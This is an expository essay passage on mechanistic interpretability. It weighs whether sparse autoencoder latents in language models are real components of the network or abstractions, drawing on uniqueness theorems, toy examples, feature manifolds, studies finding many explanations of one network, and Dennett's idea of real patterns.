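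Even in the toy networks, the stored features were not always the ones supplied. In one experiment, six features came in three pairs. The members of a pair were always active together, but their strengths were unrelated. When the features were very rare, a network with two dimensions stored all six in a hexagon, with partners side by side. As the researchers made the features more common, the pairs merged one by one, until the network stored three directions, each for the combined strength of a pair. Someone who counted the features in the inputs would still have found six. This result supports the realist in one respect, because the number of components was a fact about the network that the researchers had to discover.

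### How many activations can fix a decomposition

Elhage and colleagues suggested using sparse coding, which is what SAEs do, to search for the feature directions in a real network after training. The search uses only activations, so the realist needs a reason to think that only one dictionary fits a large collection of them.

In the simplest case, three directions in the plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, are 120° apart, as before, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with any positive strength. All the activations then lie on three rays from the origin. If a dictionary may use only one direction at a time, each direction covers one ray, so a three-direction dictionary can describe the data only if its directions are d₁, d₂ and d₃.

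With any other three directions, some activations need more terms or can't be reconstructed exactly. If we turn the original three by 30°, the activation (1, 0), which was 1 d₁, becomes 1.15 of one new direction plus 0.58 of another. Activations on the other rays also need two terms instead of one. The sum of the coefficients, which an SAE's sparsity penalty measures, rises from 1 to 1.73.

Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to show that a simple decoder recovers the feature values exactly. If the activation is 2 d₂, its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (0, 2, 0).

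The dictionary is no longer unique if two of the three features can be active together in any proportion, because the activations then fill the whole plane. The original directions describe every point with at most two terms, but so do any three directions that surround the origin, such as the original ones turned by 30°. Unless we also know how often different activations occur, we have no reason to prefer d₁, d₂ and d₃.

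More dimensions can restore uniqueness. If three features point along the three edges that meet in the corner of a room, and at most two are active at once, every activation lies on the floor or on one of two walls. A single point on the floor can be explained by many pairs of directions along the floor, but the floor and walls meet only along the three edges, so these intersections give the feature directions.

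### The uniqueness theorem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, call features atomic if they form the dictionary from which the activations are built. Their Theorem 1 shows that, under certain conditions, no other efficient dictionary describes the same activations. Mathematicians had already proved uniqueness among dictionaries with the same number of directions and the same sparsity, and the new theorem also covers dictionaries that differ in both. The researchers proved restricted versions themselves, then used AI to prove the final statements. They have published proofs checked in the proof language Lean.

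The theorem assumes that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of the M atomic directions. The directions have length 1, and the weights, which are the feature values, are never negative.

It also assumes that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out, a property known as lower restricted isometry. Take any list of coefficients v₁ to v_M, positive or negative, of which at most 2K are non-zero. The condition is

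‖v₁a₁ + … + v_M a_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The number 2K appears because two descriptions with at most K terms each differ in at most 2K coefficients. If both gave the same activation, their difference would add up to zero, which the condition forbids. So within one dictionary, each activation has only one description with at most K terms. The three directions in the plane meet the condition for K = 1, with γ = 0.7. They fail it for K = 2, because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0.

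The remaining condition, richness, requires that for every possible group of K features, there are activations in which only those features are active and their values vary freely. Formally, the lists of values for a group must not all fit into finitely many subspaces of fewer than K dimensions. For K = 2, this means the two values must occur in infinitely many different ratios. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together in the same proportion, one direction could represent both, and the activations would contain no evidence that there were two features.

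A rival dictionary must also describe every activation exactly and satisfy the same isometry condition for its own sparsity. If it has m directions and uses at most k at a time, Peng and colleagues call it efficient when it has the same m and k as the atomic dictionary, or a smaller k, or a smaller m with k below 2K. This leads to the following results:

| Directions in the rival | Used at a time | Can it describe all the activations? |
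|---|---|---|
| M | K | Only if it is the atomic dictionary in a different order |
| Any number | Fewer than K | No |
| Fewer than M | Fewer than 2K | No |
| Fewer than M | 2K or more | The theorem does not exclude it |
| M | More than K | The theorem does not exclude it |
| More than M | K or more | The theorem does not exclude it |

One larger rival dictionary is the atomic dictionary plus a direction that no activation uses, like a latent that never fires in a large SAE.

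A small example shows why a dictionary with fewer directions needs longer descriptions. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. The activation (3, 4) is 5 times the middle direction. Without the middle direction, the activation is 3 (1, 0) + 4 (0, 1), which has two terms instead of one. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree by itself, they would then need to combine "sidewalktree" with another invented word, "nosidewalk".

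Doubling K is only the minimum cost. A further theorem in the same paper applies to almost every arrangement of the atomic directions in n dimensions, provided that the features are rich and both dictionaries have more than n directions. A rival with m directions, fewer than M, must then use at least

1 + (n − 1)(M − m)/M

directions on some input. One of the models that the researchers study has 3,072 dimensions. Removing 10% of the directions in such a space would require at least 309 terms for some activation, whereas their largest SAEs use 128.

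The proof of Theorem 1 resembles the example of the room. Each group of K features spans a flat sheet of K dimensions, such as the floor. A rival also has finitely many sheets, one for each group of its own directions that it can use together. By richness, the activations on the floor cannot all lie on a finite number of lines, so a single rival sheet must contain the whole floor. If the rival also uses K directions at a time, its sheets have the same dimension as the atomic ones, so each atomic sheet must coincide with the rival sheet that contains it. Two atomic sheets that share exactly one feature meet along that feature's direction. The matching rival sheets must meet along the same direction, so the rival contains it too.

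For smaller rivals, the researchers link each atomic direction to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. They show that if the rival uses fewer than 2K directions at a time, each atomic direction can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival therefore has at least M directions, so it isn't smaller.

### How far uniqueness supports realism

Theorem 1 shows what follows if the linear representation hypothesis holds in Peng and colleagues' strict form, and they say it does not prove that atomic features exist. They add that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis, since SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. They respond with the recovery principle, a further result that concerns imperfect SAEs and yields three predictions. They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn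 a whole text into a single vector, and left tests on residual streams to future work.

In practice, SAEs do not meet Theorem 1's requirement of an exact representation. Even Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents left an error that made GPT-4's predictions much worse. The SAE may be at fault, and an exact sparse dictionary could still exist, or part of the activation may not be a sparse sum of fixed directions. Theorem 1 cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct, and its guarantee does not cover approximate representations. In the earlier example of x = (2, 0.3), allowing an error made the number of components depend on the sparsity penalty.

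Richness is also an idealisation. A model can process only finitely many texts up to a given length, so its activations always lie on finitely many lines through the origin, and the condition strictly fails for any K above 1. A finite number of activations can still rule out rivals of a known size. If a rival has four directions and uses two at a time, it has six possible pairs. Seven activations on the floor, no two of them on the same line through the origin, must include two that belong to the same pair, and that pair spans the whole floor. But for a dictionary of 131,072 directions used 128 at a time, the number of possible groups has more than 400 digits, so no dataset is large enough for this argument.

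Finite data also allow a trivial dictionary with one direction for every distinct activation, used one at a time. If no two activations lie on the same line, this dictionary meets all the conditions for K = 1 with some, possibly tiny, value of γ. It is then the unique efficient dictionary by the theorem, even though each of its "features" amounts to "is exactly this text". Requiring a reasonably large γ rules this dictionary out, because similar texts have nearly parallel activations, and two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 limit γ to 0.1. Whether a dictionary counts as atomic therefore depends partly on how much overlap between directions the researcher allows.

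Richness also requires every group of K features to occur without the others, which is impossible if one feature implies another. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1), and every text about a dog is also about an animal. A text with an animal value of 2 and a dog value of 1 has the activation (2, 1). If we change the dog direction to (−1, 1), the same activation is 3 (1, 0) + 1 (−1, 1), and the descriptions of texts about other animals don't change. Both dictionaries are equally sparse. Peng and colleagues recognise this case and note that each feature is active on the same texts under all the alternatives. But the vector that "dog" contributes differs between them, and a realist who takes that vector to be a component needs to know which one it is. The scholastics denied real composition for genus and species, which are the same kind of pair as "animal"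 and "dog".

A unique description also need not describe parts. In the three-ray example, the dictionary is unique, but each activation has only one term, so no activation is composed of parts. The directions sort the activations into three kinds, just as "animal" names a whole man and not one of his parts. The example cannot pass the separability test because removing the only term leaves nothing. When K is above 1, there are several terms to separate, but the theorem does not show what the network would do if one were missing.

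Uniqueness also doesn't establish a causal contribution. Suppose the next layer uses only the first coordinate of the activations on the three rays. That coordinate is 2 for 2 d₁ and −1 for both 2 d₂ and 2 d₃, so the rest of the network responds identically to two of the directions, even though the activations determine three. Theorem 1 depends only on which activations occur, so its conclusion would hold whatever the later layers did. Shi and colleagues therefore treat identifying a direction and showing its causal use as separate claims, and showing causal use requires an intervention such as steering.

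The realist's best reply is that finding an exact sparse dictionary would be remarkable, because most collections of vectors cannot be written exactly as combinations of a few directions from one shared list. If a network's activations could be, the simplest explanation would be that earlier layers detect features separately and add a fixed direction for each. The terms of the sum would then exist before the activation, as they must if they are prior to the whole. If this explanation is right, the network must also have a mechanism, somewhere before the activation, that writes each direction when its feature is present. Researchers can check the weights for this mechanism without an SAE.

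## The case that features are abstractions

On the view that features are abstractions, a latent marks a regularity in the inputs that has left a trace in the activations, and it need not match any unit that the network computes with. The Arabic latent could therefore fire on Arabic script and hardly anything else even if a search of the weights found no mechanism that writes its direction.

The argument that features are abstractions starts from how SAEs learn. Training uses only a list of activations, so a researcher could save the activations to a file, delete the language model and still train the same SAE. In effect, training searches for a short description of that list, much as file compression does. A program that compresses English text gives "ing" a short code because the string is common, which doesn't show that writers assemble their sentences from such strings.

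*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) calculates which features would get a latent in a simple case where each feature is either absent or present with length 1, and all features are at right angles. Whenever a feature occurs, it adds a squared error of 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the penalty λ if it has one. A latent for a feature that occurs on a fraction p of inputs therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). With λ = 0.1, the reduction is 0.009 for a feature on 1% of inputs and 0.00009 for one on 0.01%. An SAE with N latents does best by covering the N most common features, regardless of how much each one affects the model's output.

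A realist can reply that the language model's own training also favored forming units around regularities in text, because these help it predict text. The model has therefore probably formed units around many of them. This is a fair point about common regularities in general, but it doesn't show that any particular latent matches a unit.

### A network that draws animals

The giraffe objection describes a case in which an SAE's latents don't match the units the model computes with. In it, a transformer draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers alone, without using the concept of a giraffe. If researchers trained an SAE on these later layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, its latents might well stand for animals such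 as "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary might add a latent for "fat giraffe".

Suppose there are two variables instead of fifty, so each activation is (furriness, size), with an elephant at (0, 5), a giraffe at (3, 4) and a bear at (4, 3). A dictionary with one direction for furriness and one for size describes the giraffe exactly, with coefficients 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary with a giraffe direction, (0.6, 0.8), also describes it exactly, but with one coefficient of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. So a giraffe latent lowers the loss, if the dictionary has enough latents for all the animals. A fat giraffe at (3, 5) is slightly off the giraffe direction, so using the giraffe latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.36, which adding one more latent can remove.

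By the SAE's standard, the animal dictionary reconstructs the data better than the network's own variables do, but it explains poorly how the network works. Suppose someone sets the variables to (1, 2), which suits a unicorn. The later layers draw the unicorn even if none appeared in training, but in the animal dictionary the same activation is 0.67 elephant plus 1.67 giraffe.

Furriness also does better than "giraffe" on the separability test. Setting furriness to zero in the giraffe's activation leaves an animal of the same size with no fur. Removing the giraffe term leaves (0, 0), which isn't a giraffe with something missing. The word "giraffe" describes the whole activation by its kind, just as "animal" describes a whole man for Aquinas.

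Proponents of the objection argue that it applies beyond the drawing network, because good variables for a computation are generally not sparse. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and volume, which always have values and can occur in any combination. A few such variables can describe an enormous number of states. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages such variables because they would all be active on every input. Theorem 1 does not apply here either. Peng and colleagues consider dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, of which each activation uses only a few, whereas the drawing network uses all fifty variables every time.

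Realists answer that a language model is not much like the drawing network, because it does a huge number of different tasks. It might draw an animal, continue a Latin sentence or complete a piece of code, but it hardly ever does all of these on one input. Under superposition, the model can store the variables for all these tasks in the same dimensions. The animal variables are dense while the model is drawing and zero the rest of the time, so they are sparse over the whole dataset. An SAE could cover them with fifty latents that fire together, or with a thousand latents for single animals. The second option leaves fewer latents for other tasks. This reply is persuasive for small dictionaries but weakens as dictionaries grow, because a large enough dictionary also has room for the thousand animal latents.

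Some evidence suggests that latents don't just become narrower in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,096 latents to five larger ones, with up to 131,072, on two embedding models. In one model, 72.6% of the smaller SAE's directions had a match in every larger SAE, and in the other, 69.4% did. The larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the small ones and added narrow ones. The clusters from k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, only got smaller, which is closer to what one would expect from the giraffe objection.

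These results suggest that "fat giraffe" doesn't always replace "giraffe". But "giraffe" could still be an abstraction, because a stable regularity in the inputs would also show up at every dictionary size. The matches are also loose, since Peng and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows two directions to be about 45° apart. That is still far closer than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions.

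### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Another example, from a discussion of what counts as a computational primitive, makes it harder to choose between descriptions. A network names the object in an image, which is a red cube, a red egg, a blue cube or a blue egg. One layer holds two variables, colour and shape, and the next layer uses them to pick the word. Researchers have examined the network on twenty images.

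Let colour be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape be 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube then has the activation (1, 1) and a blue egg (−1, −1). There are at least three ways to describe this layer:

| Description | What it lists | Terms for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | Colour and shape | 2 |
| Four features | The four kinds of object | 1 |
| Twenty features | The individual images | 1 |

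All three are correct on the twenty images. An SAE's latents can't go below zero, so it would need four latents, for red, blue, cube and egg, to express the two-feature description. This is the same number it would need for the four objects. The sparsity penalty for the red cube is 2λ when the SAE describes it as red plus cube, but only 1.41λ when it uses a single red-cube latent. The penalty therefore leads the SAE to learn latents for objects instead of properties, even with no extra room in the dictionary.

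Real networks would also store minor details, such as whether the surface is furry or translucent. If blue eggs tend to be furry, a blue-egg latent can include some fur in its direction, while the colour and shape latents don't. The four-object description then has both a smaller error and a smaller penalty than the description by colour and shape. With a still larger dictionary, the best solution may be one latent per image, which leaves no error. Enlarging an SAE could therefore take it from two features to four and then to twenty, moving it further from the variables the network computes with.

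Looking at the next layer doesn't show which description is right. Suppose its unit for the answer "red cube" adds colour and shape, which gives 2 for a red cube, 0 for a red egg or a blue cube, and −2 for a blue egg. Adding colour and shape is the same as taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 1), which is the red-cube direction. So one can describe the same weights as combining two properties or as detecting one kind of object.

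A realist has to look at the earlier layers instead. If some neurons write the colour coordinate and others write the shape coordinate, damaging the first group should make red and blue objects indistinguishable while cubes and eggs stay distinct. The two-feature description predicts this directly, while the four-object description can accommodate it only by changing all four objects in a coordinated way. Describing properties also has the advantage of needing fewer latents in richer cases. With ten two-valued properties, one latent per value makes 20, while one per combination makes 1,024.

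The example was meant to show that features lie on a spectrum. At one end they record memorised cases, in the middle they group inputs that the network treats alike, and at the other end they are the primitives of its computation. Features anywhere on the spectrum can be useful. Software testers routinely divide inputs into classes and test one member of each, and someone who had confirmed that a network treats all red cubes alike could likewise test it on just one. The network itself may also store some knowledge as memorised cases. There is probably no compact rule for celebrities' birth dates, so features for individual people might be as close to the primitives as anyone can get.

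### The strong feature hypothesis

Much work on SAEs conflates claims that critics want to separate. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent many of their variables as directions. The strong version holds that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Neither version requires monosemanticity, the further assumption that every direction has a single meaning a person could state. Combining the strong version with monosemanticity gives the strong feature hypothesis, according to which a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe everything a network does.

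The critics think there is good evidence for the weak version and find superposition plausible, but they doubt the rest. Suppose a network repeats an operation several times and stores the count along one direction in its activations. The count would be as real a variable as anything in the network, but it needn't correspond to any property of the input or output, so researchers who label latents by looking at the texts on which they fire would have trouble recognising it. It is also unclear which concepts are simple enough to deserve their own feature. Even for a seemingly simple concept like "dog", nothing obvious determines whether a network should have one feature for all dogs, one for each breed, or both.

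Another worry is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't represent in any particular place. Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions rated it best. The program stores the chosen move in a variable, but it may not store the reason anywhere. Similarly, many small habits could together make a network follow the rule for how knights move, even if none of them encodes the rule. A list of features would miss such knowledge even if every feature on it were real. A feature on the list may also explain less than it seems to. An Arabic feature shows in what form a model stores the fact that a text is Arabic, but not whether the model inferred this from the alphabet alone or also from grammar, which would be a quite different achievement.

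These objections weaken the idea of a complete catalogue more than they weaken realism about components. A realist can agree that the counter is a component and add that nobody has a good label for it. Tacit knowledge shows that some of what a network can do isn't in its features, but other things it can do could be. However, a realist can't treat an easily understood label as evidence that a latent is a component, or the lack of one as evidence that it isn't.

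### What an SAE is able to find

The encoder's design also affects which latents a sparse autoencoder learns. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the last step of several encoders as a projection, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list of a permitted kind. For example, ReLU turns (2, −1, 0.5) into (2, 0, 0.5), and TopK with k = 1 turns the same list into (2, 0, 0).

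An SAE's activation function determines the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If three groups of activations lie on a line at −3, 1 and 3, no ReLU latent can fire on the middle group alone. Before ReLU, the latent's value changes at a constant rate along the line, so if it is positive at 1, it must also be positive at −3 or at 3. A TopK latent's region is more flexible because whether it fires also depends on the other latents' values, but the region still depends mainly on the activation's direction. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, whether few or many are needed to represent it.

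Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a latent fires on every point in a cluster and on nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in which the cluster varied.

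They then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which compares an activation's distance to a set of learned reference points and can use a different number of latents for each input. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. On DINOv2, a vision model, some of its latents picked out a few classes of image perfectly, including the French horn and the petrol pump. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose. It relies on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it can produce overly specialised latents. Their experiments also concentrated on concepts that exclude one another.

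Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". A realist may accept this and compare SAEs to instruments. An X-ray shows bones much better than muscles, but the bones are real. Hindupur and colleagues also write of the true structure of the data, which an encoder can match or fail to match, so they assume there is something to get right. But in these experiments, that structure consisted of classes of inputs. If a latent fires on exactly the images of French horns, it picks out one of these classes, but so far there is no reason to think it is also a part of the network's activations. The results show that one SAE's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. They don't settle whether a concept that an SAE does find is a unit of the network's computation.

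### Circles cut into directions

In some cases researchers have a good idea of what the network's own unit looks like, and it isn't a direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days of the week lie on a circle in the activations of several language models. The circle lies in a plane, so describing a day takes two numbers.

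Two numbers may describe one two-dimensional feature or two separate features that happen to occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent. Both coordinates are also non-zero at most points, so they are usually active together. This definition is too strict for noisy activations, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to splitting.

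"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used SAEs to find circles for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. It grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months. In Mistral 7B, the circle for days also seems to represent time continuously rather than as seven separate points.

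An SAE's sparsity penalty favours breaking such a circle into separate latents. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps of about 51°, so that Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Describing Tuesday with latents along the two axes takes a total value of 1.41, but a latent for Tuesday alone needs a value of only 1. Seven day latents, one active at a time, therefore have the lowest penalty. If the data contain only these seven points, the day latents also satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1 for K = 1, so they form the unique efficient dictionary. Yet a network that adds two days by rotating the circle through 103° doesn't use the seven directions separately, so the circle matches its computation better than the day latents do, even though the day latents are sparser and unique.

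Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on an artificial circle. As the number of latents grew, the SAEs covered the circle with shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly. A latent used for the circle can't represent a rarer feature. In a simulation with one such shape and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The outcome depends on whether the loss from the shape falls more slowly than the frequencies of the other features.

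Real SAEs may not tile so finely. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues think is more realistic, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Fine tiling should also produce many pairs of latents that point in almost the same direction, but SAEs for Gemma 2 had few. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs tile finely. Even if an SAE used only four latents along two axes to represent a circle, those latents would not be four components, because a circle has no natural axes and any rotated pair would work equally well.

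More recent evidence comes from a larger model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curved shapes, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for days, years, colours and temperatures. They moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday and found that the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. They then examined how five types of SAE described these shapes, and distinguished three possibilities:

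- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, and the same latents fire at every point.
- In *shattering*, different latents fire on different regions, with almost no overlap.
- In *dilution*, many redundant latents fire in overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the shape.

The SAEs mostly showed dilution. Their reconstructions of a shape kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. In the shape for years, many latents tracked the last digit, so they fired once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group of latents carries the geometry. The group is also hard to find. On the shapes for colours, days and temperatures, sorting latents by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not group them correctly. Sorting them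 by which ones fire together worked better.

This would explain why steering with a single latent can go wrong. In the days example, adding the Tuesday direction to Monday's activation gives (1.62, 0.78), which has a length of 1.8. That is well outside the circle, so the later layers may never have received a similar input. This would also explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different latents, since a circle can be cut into arcs in many equally good ways.

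A realist can accept all this by giving up the claim that components are one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many sparse features, each of which may have several dimensions and can't be reduced further. The circle would then be a real component, and the day latents would be convenient divisions of it. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar sum of manifolds as a model, though they do not claim that networks satisfy it. If Engels and colleagues are right, activations have real parts, but the SAE's dictionary doesn't list them. A realist who takes this position concedes most of what the abstraction view claims about latents such as "Tuesday".

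### Several explanations of one network

The realist has so far appealed to how the network computes, but researchers might find more than one account of that too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. At least two simple algorithms do this. One checks that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether A is 1 without B, or B without A.

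They first looked for circuits, meaning sub-networks that still give the right answer with everything else deleted, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they tried to read the neurons as logic gates by dividing each neuron's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, or about 536 each on average.

In their other method, they started from the two algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. To test each candidate causally, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 mappings with perfect agreement, including some for each algorithm. So the same network passed a strict causal test as an implementation of two different algorithms.

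As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final section alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these explanations are compatible with each other. If several circuits can each compute XOR, the network may contain backups, and that redundancy would be a real property of the network. A neuron's activations also stay the same however one divides them into 0 and 1. Realists can point out that training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and that a language model has many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they say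 that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify what it leaves out.

This study shows that the test of causal contribution can be too easy to pass. If two incompatible algorithms both pass, passing doesn't show that the network actually uses the variables of either. None of the study's explanations used SAE latents, so it isn't direct evidence about whether a given latent is real.

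Méloux and colleagues also ask whether it matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. One could likewise require only that an explanation predict what a network will do and help people control it. An abstraction can meet that standard. Someone could use the animal dictionary to monitor the drawing network accurately for requests for giraffes. It would be less help with the unicorn, since an observer couldn't tell from the labels "elephant" and "giraffe" what the network is about to draw.

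## Intermediate views: real patterns, and variables that are not parts

The animal dictionary predicts most of what the drawing network will do, with little computation. In "Real Patterns" (1991), a paper about whether people really have beliefs, Daniel Dennett argued that success of this kind can make a pattern real, even if the thing that shows the pattern has no matching part.

### Patterns that shorten a description

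Dennett's first illustration is a set of dotted pictures. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, so that five black squares appear. It then flips the color of some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each. If the program has flipped only nine dots, a shorter description gives the rule for the squares and lists the nine exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so the exceptions take about 90. If each dot has an even chance of being flipped, the squares disappear and the rule no longer shortens the description.

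Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. Someone who accepts some errors can shorten the description further by leaving out the exceptions to a rule. Two people can therefore describe the same data by different patterns, one simple with many errors and the other complicated with few. Dennett thinks both patterns can be real, and that there need not be any further fact that makes one of them correct.

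He also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step by a fixed rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The rule applies only to individual cells, and no cell moves. But someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand steps without working through the ones in between.

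An SAE's dictionary can pass Dennett's test if a list of active latents is shorter than a list of coordinates. Suppose the residual stream has 768 dimensions, the dictionary has 32,000 latents with 32 active at a time, and every number takes 8 bits:

| Description of one activation | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 768 coordinates | 6,144 |
| 32 latents, with 15 bits to identify each and 8 for its value | 736 |
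| The same 32 latents plus the remainder | about 5,600 |

The last row assumes that the remainder has 10% of the activation's variance, spread evenly over the coordinates, so recording each coordinate at the same precision takes about 1.7 fewer bits. The dictionary takes another 197 million bits. Using it saves that many bits after about 36,000 activations if one ignores the remainder, or about 364,000 if one records it, and researchers train SAEs on billions of activations.

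This dictionary would describe a real pattern with or without the remainder, but the saving per activation is 88% without it and only 9% with it. Most of the saving therefore comes from accepting an error, and whether that error is acceptable depends on what the description is for. Gao and colleagues' results with GPT-4 show that an error that looks small by one measure can do considerable damage by another.

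Counting bits rules out some dictionaries. The trivial dictionary with one direction for every distinct activation saves nothing, because storing it takes as many bits as storing the activations. A dictionary of random directions would also save very little. But counting bits doesn't single out one dictionary among serious rivals. In the drawing network, a list of animals and a list of attributes may both shorten the description, so both would be real patterns.

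The result also depends on which data the dictionary has to describe. The dictionary could be used to shorten a list of activations, of the model's outputs, or of the effects of altering an activation. The animal dictionary does well on the first list but would do badly on the third if the alterations produced unicorns.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise treat structure as compressibility, but they accept only some compressions as explanations. For example, a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They also want an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer and not only its final output, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. They are more realist than Dennett, because they think a network's internal structure already contains an ideal explanation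 of its behaviour, and they argue that there is only one. They compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit before they can look for them. But if two dictionaries add up to the same activations, they match the model equally well, so choosing between them depends largely on the further requirement that an explanation follow the model's own steps.

A real pattern is close to Harper's virtual distinction, since it needs a basis in the thing but no separate part. It is a little nearer to the real end of the scale, because it exists even if nobody describes it.

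### The 2026 exchange over language models

Linguists and philosophers have recently argued over what Dennett's account implies for language models. The exchange appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles with comments from other researchers and a reply. In the main article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defended the middle position that language models learn a good deal of grammatical structure without making linguistic theory redundant. They used Dennett's idea of real patterns to explain how a theory of grammar can be true of a brain or a network that has no separate mechanism for each rule.

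One of their examples is agreement between subject and verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. GPT-2 nearly always gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in such sentences. Raw probabilities can hide this kind of regularity. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in the verb. In Dennett's terms, grammar is the pattern and word frequency is part of the noise. The agreement rule is short and predicts the results of many comparisons, but its success doesn't show that GPT-2 has a component for "subject".

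Nefdt and Ladyman questioned this use of the idea in *The language of real patterns*. According to Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Nefdt and Ladyman asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the article had the account backwards. In the Game of Life, simple rules at the bottom produce complicated patterns above them, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a messy system at the bottom and a tidy theory above it.

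They answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Someone who has never thought about what the moon is made of still believes that it isn't made of cheese, so probably nothing in their head consistently corresponds to this belief. Yet we predict people's behaviour very well by attributing beliefs to them. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a pattern can be "genuinely explanatory, not just a convenient fiction" without mapping neatly onto any single mechanism.

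The comparison with beliefs suits a latent's label better than its direction. The label "this text is in Arabic script" could be true of a model's state in the way a belief attribution is true of a person, with no single mechanism behind it. But an SAE also assigns the latent a particular vector, and a value for each input. That is a more specific claim than attributing a belief, and it can be wrong even if the label predicts the model's behaviour.

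Nefdt and Ladyman also connect real patterns with modal structure, which concerns what could or must happen as well as what has happened. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt hold that language models are good models of some aspects of human language to the extent that they capture its modal structure. This suggests a stricter test for dictionaries than whether they shorten a file of saved activations. A dictionary would have to give the right predictions for inputs and altered activations that were not used to train it.

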